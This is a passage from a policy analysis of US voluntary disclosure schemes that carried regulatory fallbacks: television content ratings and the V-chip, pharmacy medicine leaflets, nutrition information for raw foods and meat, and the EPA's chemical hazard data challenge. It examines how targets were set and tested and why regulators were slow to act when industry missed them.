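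Counting companies understates the gap, because NBC was one of the largest networks. Gloria Tristani, an FCC commissioner, explained the effect in a statement that the FCC published with its decision. A parent who set the V-chip to block programmes with a V might assume that this covered every channel, but violent programmes on NBC would carry no V and get through. To stop them, the parent would have to block a whole age category on every channel, including non-violent programmes. NBC's absence therefore made the disclosures of the companies that joined less useful.

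Her colleague Harold Furchtgott-Roth drew the opposite conclusion. He praised NBC and BET for resisting political pressure and warned that a scheme stops being voluntary once the government pressures companies to join. He wrote that under the Act, the FCC's involvement in ratings was "now at an end".

### Use and accuracy

The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, surveyed parents about the ratings over the following decade. Its 2007 results, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, showed that half of parents had used the ratings to guide their children's viewing and 28 percent used them often. Most parents who used them found them at least somewhat useful. Only 15 percent of all parents had used the V-chip, up from 7 percent in 2001.

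Kaiser also tested whether parents understood the labels, and many did not. Among parents of children aged two to six, 28 percent knew that TV-Y7 meant a programme for children of seven and over, while 13 percent thought it meant the reverse. Only 12 percent knew that FV had to do with violence, and 8 percent thought it meant "family viewing". Of all parents, 52 percent thought most programmes had the right rating and 39 percent thought most did not. Measuring the accuracy of the ratings, rather than parents' opinions of it, requires watching a sample of programmes and comparing their content with the labels.

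In 2007 the FCC concluded that the ratings and the V-chip had limited effect in protecting children from violent television. If the law's fallback had remained in force, this finding might have triggered it. But the agency could only suggest options to Congress, such as limiting the hours when violent programmes could air. Congress responded by ordering a study of newer blocking technology.

In 2019 Congress gave the FCC 90 days to report on the accuracy of the ratings and on the monitoring board. The FCC received nearly 1,800 comments, according to TV Tech's *FCC Unsure of TV Content Ratings Accuracy*. Broadcasting & Cable's *FCC Can't Say if TV Content Ratings Are Accurate* reports that virtually all the commenters were unhappy with some aspect of the ratings, their oversight or the programmes themselves. The FCC, which had accepted the rating system more than twenty years earlier, said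 it had too little time to reach a conclusion on the ratings' accuracy.

The FCC was more definite about the board, which it found was not open enough to the public. The Washington Times (2019) reported that the board had no telephone number and no up-to-date website. The FCC suggested random audits, an annual public meeting and reports on complaints, but it could not order any of them.

Networks and producers rate their own programmes, and critics blame inaccurate ratings on the incentives this creates. The Parents Television Council (2019), a campaign group, argued that a network profits from an inaccurate rating while its own employees are responsible for getting the rating right. A milder rating can give a programme a larger audience and reassure advertisers. Networks therefore have a motive to rate programmes too mildly, but only checks of programme content could show how often they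 act on it.

The three trade associations behind the original system gave the industry's fullest reply in their *Joint Comments* (MPA, NAB and NCTA, 2026). The board has published annual reports since the FCC's review, and in 2020 it began quarterly spot checks. Four groups, each including a member from a public interest organisation, select programmes at random across different times of day and platforms. The checks have led to about two rating or label changes a year. Hart Research surveyed 1,062 parents for the board in 2024, and 83 percent said they used the ratings and 91 percent said they understood them.

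The figures on use are encouraging and fit the rise in the use of blocking tools. The figure on understanding is weaker evidence, because Hart's respondents rated their own understanding, while Kaiser had asked what particular labels meant. Two corrections a year could mean that the ratings are accurate or that the checkers are lenient. To tell which, an outside researcher would need to know how many programmes the checkers watched, and would preferably rate some of the same programmes independently.

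The associations also point out that the board receives few complaints about ratings. The FCC (2026) counted only about a dozen relevant letters and messages in the board's latest annual report. But people may not know that the board exists, and far more of them write when the FCC asks. The FCC has also noted that eight of the 16 organisations listed as board members are media companies, and another four are trade associations that media companies fund.

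### The dispute in 2026

The FCC reopened the subject in April 2026. In a notice, it asked whether the 2019 suggestions had worked, whether streaming services rate programmes consistently, and whether children's programmes with transgender or non-binary themes should carry a different rating or a label. According to TV Tech's *Free Press Argues FCC Lacks Authority to Regulate Children's Programming Ratings*, the notice drew more than 31,000 comments. Thirteen Republican state attorneys general wanted to scrap the industry's system and let viewers rate programmes instead.

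The trade associations raise a legal objection, saying the FCC's authority to set up a rating system lapsed when it accepted theirs in March 1998. Free Press, a public interest group, takes a similar view, as do 68 House members whose letter Winslow (2026) describes in *House Dems `Strongly Oppose’ FCC Attempts to `Censor’ Transgender Content*. Senator Markey (2026), who was the chief architect of the ratings requirement as a congressman, accused the agency of putting government pressure on speech. *Carr Slams House Democrats Opposed to Alerting Parents to LGBTQ Content* (Hearn, 2026) reports that FCC chairman Brendan Carr answered the House members on 22 September, arguing that parents should know when programmes for young children include such themes.

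The text of section 551 supports the objectors. The FCC never found that the industry had failed, and Congress provided no second review. The agency can therefore hold inquiries and write letters, but would need a new law to impose a label. Parents who complain only that networks apply the existing labels too leniently face the same obstacle.

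## Leaflets with prescription medicines in the United States

Congress set two percentage targets for medicine leaflets, whereas it never said how good television ratings had to be. The FDA paid for studies to check whether the private sector met the targets, and the private sector missed both. In August 2026, more than 25 years after the first target date, the FDA still had not finished a rule to replace the private leaflets.

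American pharmacy staff staple these printed leaflets to the bag or put them inside it. According to the FDA's *Prescription Drug Leaflets Need Improvement* (2008), pharmacies usually buy the text from outside companies, which base it on the FDA-approved information for health professionals. The FDA does not approve the leaflets, and the drug's manufacturer does not help write them.

### How Congress stopped the 1995 rule

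The FDA had already tried once to regulate patient information. In 1979 it proposed requiring written information for most prescription medicines, but its final rule in 1980 covered far fewer. It revoked that rule in 1982, partly because the private sector gave assurances that it would meet the rule's goals, according to the FDA's *Current Status of Useful Written Prescription Drug Information for Consumers* (2003). Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule* attributes the withdrawal to the incoming Reagan administration. The people negotiating over leaflets in the 1990s therefore had a precedent for the government withdrawing a final rule partly because of industry promises.

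The FDA tried again in August 1995 with a two-part proposal. Manufacturers would have to write FDA-approved "Medication Guides" for a limited number of drugs that posed a serious public health concern. For all other drugs, the agency would leave leaflets to the private sector but set the targets that Congress later adopted: useful leaflets for 75 percent of patients by 2000 and 95 percent by 2006. The proposal in effect included a discretionary fallback. If the private sector missed the targets, the FDA would either make the guides compulsory for drugs in general or ask the public whether it should, according to the FDA's *Medication Guides* (2023).

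At a workshop in February 1996, consumer groups strongly supported the proposal. Health professionals' organisations, leaflet publishers and drug industry associations said they too wanted better information, but disputed some of the FDA's assumptions and opposed some organisational details. In August, while the agency was still reviewing comments, Congress passed section 601 of Public Law 104–180, the act that funded the FDA. Sasich and Wolfe, in *Comments on a FDA Survey*, call the section a compromise that followed an attempt to block the rule through the agency's budget. Both worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted compulsory leaflets.

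Congress kept the FDA's targets but barred it from regulating voluntary leaflets if private organisations produced an acceptable plan within 120 days. This ban did not cover compulsory guides for drugs with serious risks, and the FDA issued that part of its proposal as a final rule in December 1998. It expected to need guides for no more than five to ten products a year, but by 2023 it counted over 550 guides, an average of 20 to 25 a year. The agency was evidently willing to regulate patient information where it still could.

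A missed target would remove the bar and require the Secretary of Health and Human Services to seek public comment, but Congress set no deadline for this and had no rule ready to apply. Sasich and Wolfe thought the Secretary could bring back the 1995 proposal after hearing comments, but it would have been more than five years old by then. Congress also did not say who would check whether the 2006 target had been met.

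### What counted as useful

The Department of Health and Human Services asked the Keystone Center, a non-profit mediation organisation, to bring the parties together. The 34 members of the Steering Committee for the Collaborative Development of a Long-Range Action Plan first met on 18 September 1996, eleven weeks before the deadline of 4 December. They met seven times and presented their *Action Plan for the Provision of Useful Prescription Medicine Information* (1996) in December. Members agreed to support the plan as a whole even if they disliked parts of it, and some attached letters giving their own views. The Secretary accepted the plan in January 1997.

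Congress had also asked for an assessment of how well existing leaflets worked. The committee wrote that 120 days was too short for a comprehensive assessment, so it had to set standards without knowing how far the leaflets fell short of them.

The plan added two qualities to the four that Congress had required, which included accuracy and legibility. A leaflet also had to be up to date and useful, meaning that it enabled a patient to use the medicine properly, get the most benefit from it and avoid harm. To be accurate, a leaflet had to be consistent with the information that the FDA had approved for the drug.

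The plan also listed eleven components that a leaflet should contain, including the drug's uses, its contraindications (circumstances in which a patient should not take it), precautions, and the symptoms of serious or frequent side effects. Warnings had to be detailed enough for a patient to tell a life-threatening danger from a minor discomfort.

The definition was fairly precise about what a leaflet should contain, but Congress had not said how much a leaflet could leave out and still count as useful. If 100 patients each got a leaflet with half of the required information, a pass mark of 40 percent would mean that all of them had received useful information and that the industry had beaten both targets. At a pass mark of 60 percent, none of them would have received useful information.

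### The leaflets of 1999 and 2001

The FDA hired the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, which represents the state bodies that license pharmacists, to try out a method of scoring. In 1999 trained shoppers posing as patients took prescriptions for three common drugs to 306 pharmacies in eight states. They received a leaflet with 87 percent of the 918 prescriptions. A panel of experts then judged the leaflets, and the FDA reports the share of prescriptions that came with acceptable information of each kind:

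| What the experts judged | Share of prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Unbiased content and tone | 81% |
| Side effects and what to do about them | 69% |
| The drug and its uses | 68% |
| How to use the drug and benefit from it | 49% |
| Contraindications and what to do about them | 19% |

Sasich and Wolfe thought even these scores were too generous. The experts had found that 95.5 percent of leaflets for ibuprofen, a painkiller, at least partly met the standard for warning about severe effects on the stomach and bowel, which can be fatal. In February 2000 Sasich and Wolfe collected ibuprofen leaflets from four pharmacies in the Washington area, and none mentioned that these effects could lead to hospitalization or death. Apparently a leaflet could partly meet the standard even if it omitted the most important part of the warning.

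Four leaflets are a very small sample, though two came from chains with more than 7,900 shops between them. Sasich and Wolfe also found a contradiction in the expert panel's results. The panel gave 82.6 percent of the ibuprofen leaflets high marks for scientific accuracy, but only 12.5 percent high marks for contraindications. Leaflets seem to have scored well on accuracy because what they included was correct, even when they omitted serious risks.

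Sasich and Wolfe proposed counting a leaflet as useful only if it followed the plan's guidelines completely. This would have removed the doubt about the pass mark, but it could have made leaflets hard to read. For paroxetine, an antidepressant, they listed 25 frequent side effects that were missing from the experts' scoring form. A patient reading about all 25 might well miss the few that need a doctor's attention.

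In the national study of 2001, shoppers took prescriptions for four widely used drugs to 384 randomly selected pharmacies in 44 states, and 89 percent of the 1,367 prescriptions came with a leaflet. The experts rated the leaflets about 50 percent useful on average, according to the FDA. Fewer than 20 percent of leaflets met the criteria for specificity, legibility and comprehensibility, and fewer than 10 percent met those for contraindications, precautions and avoiding harm. Consumers also rated the leaflets, and most fell short on type size, spacing and reading difficulty.

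An average score of 50 percent doesn't measure how many patients received a useful leaflet, which is what Congress wanted to know. But so few leaflets were specific or legible enough that the private sector could have reached 75 percent only with a very low pass mark. Public Citizen's *Government to Improve Patient Drug Information Program* reports that no leaflet met all seven quality criteria in the FDA's 1995 proposal.

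### A lawsuit to get a public meeting

The FDA acknowledged in June 2002 that the private sector had missed the first target. In July its outside advisers recommended that it do more to advise and encourage the private sector to meet the second. Section 601 required the agency to ask the public about alternatives, but it did not, so Public Citizen sued in February 2003. The department settled, and Public Citizen reports that the FDA agreed to hold a public meeting and take comments on other approaches, including leaflets that the FDA would regulate.

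The missed target therefore created only a duty to ask for opinions, and it took a lawsuit to enforce that duty. The FDA scheduled the meeting for 31 July 2003 and posed four questions. Three were about how the private sector could reach the 2006 target and how the agency could help. Only the fourth was about other initiatives, such as requiring manufacturers to supply pharmacies with FDA-approved leaflets.

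The agency chose to advise publishers on how to write useful leaflets. It published draft guidance in May 2005 and the final version in July 2006. Publishers did not have to follow it, and those who wanted to had less than six months between the final version and the end of the target year.

### The second missed target

For the 2008 study, University of Florida researchers used methods similar to those of the 2001 study but took the new guidance into account. Their shoppers visited 365 pharmacies in 41 states. The FDA announced in December 2008 that the shoppers had received a leaflet with 94 percent of new prescriptions and that about 75 percent of the leaflets met the minimum criteria for usefulness.

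The FDA later reported that about 70 percent of leaflets met the criteria. This may be the share of all prescriptions, since 75 percent of 94 percent is roughly 70. Either way, at most about 70 percent of patients received an acceptable leaflet. Two years after the deadline for reaching 95 percent, the private sector still had not met the 75 percent target for 2000.

Only half of the leaflets had specific information about what patients should monitor and what to do if side effects or other problems occurred. Repetition made many of them too long, and their content still varied considerably between pharmacies. The researchers saw progress since the earlier studies, but its size is hard to judge because the 50 percent from 2001 is an average score, while the 75 percent from 2008 is the share of leaflets that passed.

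Janet Woodcock, who directed the FDA's centre for drug evaluation, said the voluntary system "has failed to provide consumers with the quality information they need". This time the FDA acknowledged, without being sued, that it had to seek public comment. In February 2009 its advisers on risk communication recommended replacing the various kinds of patient leaflet with a single document that the FDA would approve and test.

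### Fourteen years to a proposal

The FDA then spent years on the design. It showed four prototypes at a workshop in September 2009 and held a public hearing a year later, where participants disagreed about whether one page was enough. In 2012 a contractor, RTI International, tested two designs for Rheutopia, an invented arthritis drug, to see how easily readers understood them and what they remembered. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation, held four workshops for the agency. At the last, in July 2014, participants said there was enough evidence to create leaflets that would serve patients better than the existing ones.

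The FDA published its proposed rule almost nine years later, on 31 May 2023. Citeline had reported that a regulatory freeze under President Trump might delay the proposal, and its *US FDA Patient Medication Information Proposed Rule May Be Coming Soon* noted that the agency had missed a December 2022 target date.

Under the proposal, each drug's manufacturer would write a one-page document with headings for what the drug is, important safety information, common side effects and directions for use. The FDA would approve each document and publish it in a free online database. Pharmacies would have to hand it out on paper unless a patient asked for an electronic copy. The new document would replace Medication Guides.

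The FDA estimated the yearly cost at about $23 million and the yearly benefit at about $188 million, using a 3 percent discount rate. The benefit is very uncertain, with estimates ranging from $15 million, which is less than the central estimate of the cost, to $508 million. The agency could not estimate what distribution would cost pharmacies.

The comment period ended on 27 November 2023, and the FDA is reviewing the comments, according to its *Patient Medication Information (PMI)*. In September 2025 the HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) listed the rule among long-term actions and projected a final version for July 2026, but none appeared that month. On 14 August 2026, Craven (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the department had moved the rule to the final stage of its agenda. The move shows that the department is still pursuing the rule but gives little indication of when it will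 be finished, since agencies often miss the dates on these agendas, sometimes by years (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*).

In September 2025, Representatives Jared Golden and Cliff Bentz reintroduced a bill that would require a one-page, FDA-approved paper leaflet with prescription medicines. PRINTING United Alliance, a printing trade association, supports the bill and welcomed its benefit to printers of pharmaceutical literature (*The Patients' Right to Know Their Medication Act Reintroduced in the House*, 2025).

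Counting from the end of 2000 and the end of 2006, the delays in years were:

| | After the first target | After the second target |
|---|---|---|
| FDA acknowledged the miss | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Public meeting | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| FDA proposed a rule | 22.4 | 16.4 |
| Rule still unfinished in August 2026 | 25.6 | 19.6 |

The proposal also allows five years to phase in the new documents. If the FDA issued the final rule at the end of 2026, the phase-in could run until the end of 2031, 31 years after the first target date and 25 years after the second.

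### The case for private leaflets

The private scheme reached many patients quickly. By 1999 most shoppers in the pilot were getting a leaflet, and by 2008 nearly all were. The FDA could not have reached as many patients as quickly if it had insisted on approving a separate document for every drug.

Private-sector groups also objected on principle. According to Sasich and Wolfe, who were dismissive of the argument, these groups saw compulsory leaflets as an unwarranted intrusion on the professional autonomy of doctors and pharmacists. The committee allowed some flexibility in content and noted that its plan was not meant to override a professional's best judgment. There is some sense in this, because a standard leaflet could confuse or frighten a patient whose doctor has prescribed a drug for a use that the FDA has not approved.

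The FDA's own compulsory Medication Guides could also be unclear. At a hearing in 2007, participants from industry, medicine, pharmacy and consumer groups urged the agency to make the guides easier to read. They also called the programme cumbersome and complained that it had no standard system of distribution.

These are good arguments against a badly designed rule, but they don't excuse the leaflets that the shoppers collected. Professional judgment can justify giving different patients different information, but the private leaflets varied with the company that wrote them, as the FDA points out, and that had nothing to do with patients' needs. Pharmacists could also keep their autonomy while handing out leaflets that are printed in readable type and list the contraindications.

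### Did regulation seem remote?

The private sector met section 601's deadline of 4 December 1996 for submitting a plan, but missed the 2000 target by a wide margin. If it had missed the 1996 deadline, the FDA could have gone ahead with a rule that it had already drafted and opened to comment. Missing the 2000 target would only restore the agency's power and start a consultation. One would expect this pattern if companies cared about the immediate threat and discounted the distant one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because a committee of 34 can write a plan far more easily than an industry can improve the leaflets in every pharmacy in the country.

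The text about contraindications is better evidence of whether publishers expected a rule. The FDA presented the pilot results at a public workshop that began on 29 February 2000, so publishers could have known by then that this was the weakest part of their leaflets. Rewriting a paragraph for a handful of popular drugs takes little work, and one publisher's correction could reach every pharmacy that bought its text. Yet fewer than 10 percent of the leaflets from 2001 met the standard for contraindications. Publishers who expected a poor score to bring a rule that would replace their product would surely have fixed this text first.

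The way the 1980 rule ended had given them reason to feel safe, and the FDA's later slowness proved them right. At a discount rate of 7 percent, avoiding a rule that would cost 100 after 25 years would have justified spending only about 18 at the outset, even if the rule was certain to arrive.

Factors other than the remoteness of the threat could also explain the leaflets' poor quality. The FDA gave publishers no detailed guidance until 2005, and the leaflets seem to have improved afterwards. Free-riding may have played a part too. Congress judged the private sector as a whole, so a publisher that paid for better leaflets could still have faced regulation because of its competitors' poor ones. Patients seldom notice what a leaflet leaves out, so publishers had little reason to compete on quality.

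The threat was also aimed at the wrong companies, or at least missed some of the right ones. In June 2008, before the FDA announced the results of the third study, a large group representing pharmacy practice, medical consumers and medical communications companies petitioned the agency for a single-page document that the FDA would approve, so part of the private sector was asking for regulation. Pharmacies had been buying leaflets from publishers and handing them out alongside the compulsory guides, and a single document from the manufacturer could have saved them money and trouble. The fallback gave a pharmacy in that position no reason to demand better leaflets from its publisher. The petitioners withdrew their request in 2010, citing the FDA's progress towards a rule, which the agency did not propose until 2023.

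## Nutrition information for raw foods in the United States

In the 1990s, two American agencies used almost the same test to decide whether grocers could keep giving nutrition information voluntarily. The FDA applied it to raw fruit, vegetables and fish, and grocers passed all three of its surveys. The Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) applied it to raw meat and poultry. Grocers failed two of its three surveys, and the information became compulsory in January 2012, 15 years after the first failure.

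Many shops sold all these foods, so differences between companies alone can't explain the opposite results.

### How a shop passed

The FDA published its guidelines in November 1991, a year after Congress passed the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act. They covered the 20 fruits, 20 vegetables and 20 kinds of fish that Americans ate most. A shop could label the food itself or display the figures nearby, such as on a poster or in a notebook.

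Under the FDA's *Substantial compliance of food retailers with the guidelines* (2014), a shop complies if it gives nutrition figures for at least 90 percent of the listed items that it sells. The FDA checks a sample of 2,000 shops of different types and sizes, and the scheme stays voluntary if at least 60 percent of them comply. The FDA judges produce and fish separately.

Suppose a supermarket sells 36 of the 40 listed fruits and vegetables and ten of the listed fish. It needs figures for 90 percent of each, which means 33 kinds of produce (rounded up from 32.4) and nine kinds of fish. If its posters cover 34 kinds of produce and eight kinds of fish, it passes for produce but fails for fish. Suppose also that 1,240 of the 2,000 shops (62 percent) pass for produce and 1,180 (59 percent) pass for fish. Labelling then stays voluntary for produce, but the FDA has to propose compulsory rules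 for fish.

The Act allowed about a year between a failed test and binding rules. The FDA's first report was due on 8 May 1993, so if shops had failed the test then, the rules would have become binding in May 1994.

But the rules would have been mild. The Act, as given in LSU Law's *Chapter IV*, required the FDA to let shops comply with the same signs, brochures and notebooks, using figures that the FDA would supply. Shops with annual sales of $500,000 or less were exempt. Little would have changed for a shop that already had posters up, unless the FDA had added foods to the lists, but a shop without posters would have had to get some or risk penalties for selling misbranded food.

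In the bargaining models, firms volunteer because the state's rule would cost them more than the voluntary scheme. Here the rule and the scheme would have cost a shop about the same, and a grocer could also free-ride on other shops' posters. The models therefore imply that few shops would have taken part.

### Was 60 percent too low?

In 1992 Shereen Arent, a shopper, sued with two consumer groups, Public Citizen and the Center for Science in the Public Interest, arguing that both percentages were too low. The FDA defended the 90 percent figure by arguing that placards fall down and pages drop out of binders. It justified the 60 percent figure by saying that chains owned 52 percent of the shops covered by the Act, so the industry couldn't pass without the chains.

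But the FDA's figures also allow a worrying case. If every independent shop complied, the chains would have to supply only the remaining 12 percentage points. More than three quarters of chain shops could then display no nutrition information, and if their sales were typical of chains, they would account for over half of the grocery market.

In *Arent v. Shalala* (1994), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia worried about the opposite case. All the chains could comply, reaching 71 percent of the market, and the industry would still fail because small independents had ignored the guidelines. At a threshold of 80 percent, the industry could fail even if the complying shops reached 88 percent of the market. The court therefore thought 60 percent was a reasonable balance. The D.C. Circuit agreed in *Arent v. Shalala* (1995), but it told the district court to reconsider the plaintiffs'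 request for the data behind the FDA's first survey, which the plaintiffs suspected had overstated compliance.

Both cases arise because the test counts every shop once, however many customers it has. Congress had told the FDA to consider the share of the market that complying shops served. Adding a threshold for share of sales would have addressed the plaintiffs' worry, and replacing the shop count with it would have addressed the judge's too. Someone suggested separate thresholds for large and small shops, but the FDA set the idea aside in 1996 as outside the scope of the rule it was writing.

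The lawsuit also established that people could challenge a threshold in court. The FDA had argued that a higher threshold would make no difference to shoppers because shops could ignore voluntary guidelines anyway. The district judge replied that shops that ignored them risked compulsory rules. The judge added that if courts couldn't review the threshold, the FDA could set it so low that shops would always meet it while providing very little information.

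### Ready-made posters

The FDA's *Food Labeling; Guidelines for Voluntary Nutrition Labeling of Raw Fruits* (1996) explains that the agency supplied the nutrition figures, so grocers who wanted to comply paid only for display materials, not for laboratory tests. Even so, the FDA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis of the Proposed Rules to Amend the Food Labeling* (1991), which printed the word "voluntary" in quotation marks, estimated the nationwide cost at between $117 million and $155 million.

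In 1991 the Produce Marketing Association, a trade body, put together a kit for grocers with a poster, a video and a workbook, and the fruit company Dole paid for it. One of the consultants who made the kit says in the trade newsletter Perishable Pundit that the association wanted to speed up compliance and so avoid compulsory rules. The kit helped overcome free-riding because one sponsor could pay for a design that thousands of shops would use.

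The FDA ran its first survey in November and December 1992, and 75.7 percent of shops passed for produce and 73.2 percent for fish. According to the FDA's *Food Labeling; Nutrition Labeling of Raw Fruit, Vegetables, and Fish* (1994), the shops that passed accounted for 76.9 and 74.3 percent of sales, so the large chains had not stayed out as the plaintiffs feared. The later results were similar. The table also gives the results for meat and poultry, for which FSIS ran its own surveys of about 2,000 shops:

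| Survey | Fruit and vegetables | Fish | Meat and poultry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1992 | 75.7% | 73.2% | – |
| Late 1994 | 81.4% | 76.8% | – |
| June 1995 | – | – | 66.5% |
| Late 1996 | 77.8% | 74.0% | 57.7% |
| October 1999 | – | – | 54.8% |

The figures for 1994 and 1996 come from the FDA's *Food Labeling; Guidelines for Voluntary Nutrition Labeling of Raw Fruits, Vegetables, and Fish* (2006), which gives the sales-based results for 1992, so they may also be shares of sales. This is unlikely to have changed the outcome, because the two measures differed by only about one point in 1992.

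The FDA also made the test easier to pass. While it was revising the nutrition figures in 1994, it accepted posters with either the old or the proposed figures, which it called a "good faith effort" approach. In May 1996 it released the next set of figures before finishing the rule that contained them. The FDA's *Nutrient Values for the Voluntary Nutrition Labeling of Raw Fruits* (1996) explains that trade associations might otherwise not have had time to print and distribute new posters before the November survey. Shoppers lost little, since slightly outdated figures are better than none. But the trouble the FDA took to help grocers pass suggests that it was not eager to write compulsory rules.

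The surveys then seem to have stopped. When the FDA next revised the nutrition figures, two commenters asked it to make labelling compulsory. It refused in 2006, citing the results from 1992, 1994 and 1996. The Act required a new finding every two years, so four more findings had fallen due since the report on the 1996 survey. The FDA said it had "no evidence that substantial compliance does not continue", which is a weak argument because collecting that evidence was the FDA's job.

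Grocers may not have noticed that the checks had lapsed. When the Produce Marketing Association wrote to the FDA in June 2005 about new nutrition figures, Progressive Grocer's *PMA Calls for Year Delay on Nutrition Labeling* still described compliance surveys every two years. A threat of regulation can keep working for some time after checks stop if companies believe the checks are continuing.

### Meat and poultry

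The 1990 Act did not cover meat and poultry, so FSIS relied on two older laws against misbranding, which prohibit labels that are "false or misleading in any particular". FSIS reasoned that a label without nutrition information could mislead. In January 1993 it required the information on processed products. It kept nutrition labeling voluntary for single-ingredient raw meat and poultry, because processing had not changed their nutrients and it thought shoppers had a reasonable idea of what they contained.

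FSIS used the same percentages as the FDA. A shop complied if it gave nutrition information for 90 percent of the major cuts it sold, and 60 percent of shops had to comply. If fewer did, FSIS's own regulations required it to start writing a compulsory rule, but neither Congress nor FSIS had set a deadline for finishing one.

Enough shops complied in June 1995 to pass the survey, though perhaps only because the surveyors were lenient. FSIS's *Nutrition Labeling of Ground or Chopped Meat and Poultry Products* (2001) explains that they counted older posters that lacked some of the required figures, produced by the Food Marketing Institute, the supermarkets' trade association. In December 1996, when FSIS and the FDA ran a survey together, about 45 too few of the 2,000 shops complied for meat and poultry. This was a narrow miss, since the margin of error for a simple random sample of that size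 is about two percentage points. A second survey was a sensible precaution, but FSIS did not run it until October 1999, almost three years later, when the shortfall was more than 100 shops.

FSIS proposed a compulsory rule on 18 January 2001, two days before President Clinton left office. The next month nine trade associations asked for 90 more days to comment. In their letter, FMI's *Request for Extension of Comment Period for Proposed Rule on Nutrition Labeling* (2001), they pointed out that Congress had set a timetable for the FDA but not for the Department of Agriculture. FSIS granted the extension. The new administration did not openly oppose the rule. Food Engineering's *USDA to improve labeling compliance for meat, poultry* (2001) quotes the new Agriculture Secretary, Ann Veneman, calling it important for consumers.

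Because more than eight years had passed, FSIS asked for comments again in *Nutrition Labeling of Single-Ingredient Products and Ground or Chopped Meat and Poultry* (2009). It issued the final rule on 29 December 2010, effective 1 January 2012. For the major cuts, the rule made the voluntary guidelines mandatory, so a shop could still comply by displaying a poster. Ground meat, such as hamburger, needed a label on the package, with exemptions for some small businesses. Producers can set its fat content precisely, but shoppers can't see how much fat it contains.

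### Why the rule took ten years

The most likely explanation for the delay is that FSIS had no deadline. Under the FDA's timetable, a rule proposed in January 2001 would have applied to shops a year later. Each extra year saved shops without posters the cost of getting them. The medicine leaflets followed the same pattern, with an even longer delay.

The rule was also more complicated than the one the FDA would have had to write, because it covered ground meat as well as the major cuts. In 2001 the trade associations understood that work on the nutrition figures for ground beef was still going on. That might justify a year or two of delay for ground beef, but it doesn't explain the wait for the major cuts, since FSIS had published the guidelines for those in 1993 and could have made them compulsory in a separate rule.

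The delay gave opponents a new argument. They said a 1999 survey was too old to justify a rule in 2010, that the grocery trade had changed, and that participation had probably risen above 60 percent. FSIS replied in *Nutrition Labeling of Single-Ingredient Products and Ground or Chopped Meat and Poultry* (2010) that its label reviewers and shop investigators had seen no increase and that nobody had sent it evidence of one. It admitted that these observations were not survey data.

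The FDA had used almost the same reasoning in 2006 to reach the opposite result. Each agency relied on a survey about ten years old and required its critics to show that things had changed. The FDA's critics were two commenters who could hardly have surveyed 2,000 shops. The food industry was better able to pay for a new survey of meat counters, which would have been worth the cost if the industry had expected to pass.

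### Why fewer shops labelled meat

The deadline explains why FSIS was slow to act on the failure, but the cause of the failure is less clear. Posters were available to the meat trade. The trade associations' letter dates their Nutri-Facts programme to 1983, and the Food Marketing Institute had offered its materials online for several years by the time of the final rule. Participation fell between 1996 and 1999 even though FSIS had encouraged shops to use such materials.

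Part of the gap probably comes from how the agencies counted. In 1996 the FDA accepted posters with old figures, while FSIS seems to have become stricter about them. If so, the fairest comparison is between the FDA's survey of late 1994 and the FSIS survey of June 1995, when both were lenient. Meat was then 15 points behind produce and 10 behind fish. By late 1996 the gaps were 20 and 16 points. Stricter counting might therefore explain about five or six points, which would be enough to account for the narrow miss in 1996.

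The information itself may explain more. A poster about broccoli's nutrients helps sell broccoli, which is presumably why Dole was happy to pay for one about produce. In 2005 the Produce Marketing Association complained that lower figures for fibre and vitamin A could stop growers from calling some products an "excellent source" of a nutrient. A poster about beef shows shoppers how much saturated fat they are buying, so a butcher has less reason to put it up, although some cuts would look good on it.

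The threat was also weaker for meat, because grocers could see that FSIS had no timetable. The results for fish don't settle which explanation is right. Fish shares a counter with meat in some shops but came under the FDA's deadlines, and it was well ahead of meat in both comparisons, which fits a stronger threat. Its lead fits the other explanation just as well, because fish also has a healthy reputation.

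### Did shoppers use the posters?

Neither agency's test measured whether anyone read the information. The FDA took its 1992 results to show that at least three quarters of American consumers were "exposed" to it. But a shop could pass by keeping a notebook near the fish counter, and a customer who never opened it would count as exposed.

Several people who commented on the meat rule doubted that posters worked. One thought it embarrassing to stand in a shop reading them. A consumer organisation argued that posters were hard to find, awkward to use and difficult to understand. It cited a telephone survey in which 86 percent of respondents preferred labels on meat packages to posters or signs, and 80 percent couldn't tell which cuts had the least fat. Preferring labels doesn't prove that people ignore posters, but the 80 percent figure casts doubt on the original reason for keeping nutrition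 information on raw meat voluntary.

FSIS accepted that shoppers couldn't judge the nutrients in major cuts accurately, but it still allowed posters because they were cheaper. It had estimated that labelling every package of the major cuts would cost about $16.5 million a year more than labelling ground meat. It also cited a survey in which most people said they used labels when buying food, though that supports labels on packages rather than posters.

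Some in the industry thought the low participation showed that customers didn't want the information, since shops would otherwise have supplied it to win business. FSIS conceded that consumers might not be willing to pay for it. But customers can't easily demand information if they don't know that it would change what they buy.

To estimate the health benefits of the 1990 Act, the FDA used results from a programme with the supermarket chain Giant Food that had measured how customers responded to new nutrition information. A similar study of a few hundred customers at fish and meat counters was feasible and would have shown whether the posters changed what people bought.

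## Hazard data on high-volume chemicals in the United States

Grocers could copy their nutrition figures from the FDA, but many industrial chemicals had no public hazard data because companies had never run the tests or had never published the results. In 1998 the EPA looked for public data on about 2,800 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of at least a million pounds a year. It checked for data on six basic properties, including short-term toxicity and effects on reproduction, and found data on all six for 7 percent of the chemicals and on none for 43 percent.

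That October the EPA launched the High Production Volume Challenge with Environmental Defense, a campaign group, and two trade associations, the American Petroleum Institute and what is now the American Chemistry Council. Companies would volunteer to "sponsor" chemicals and publish basic hazard data for each. The EPA said it would require tests on chemicals that nobody sponsored, known as "orphans". Using this fallback was at the EPA's discretion, but the agency had set the dates itself and was relying on a power Congress had given it in 1976.

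A sponsor first sent the EPA a letter naming its chemicals, then submitted summaries of its existing studies and a plan for filling the gaps. The EPA posted these online for 120 days of public comment, after which the sponsor ran any missing tests and submitted a final data set. According to the EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program*, sponsors were to finish testing by the end of 2004, and all the data were to be public by the end of 2005. Companies could also take part through a parallel international programme if they met the 2004 deadline.

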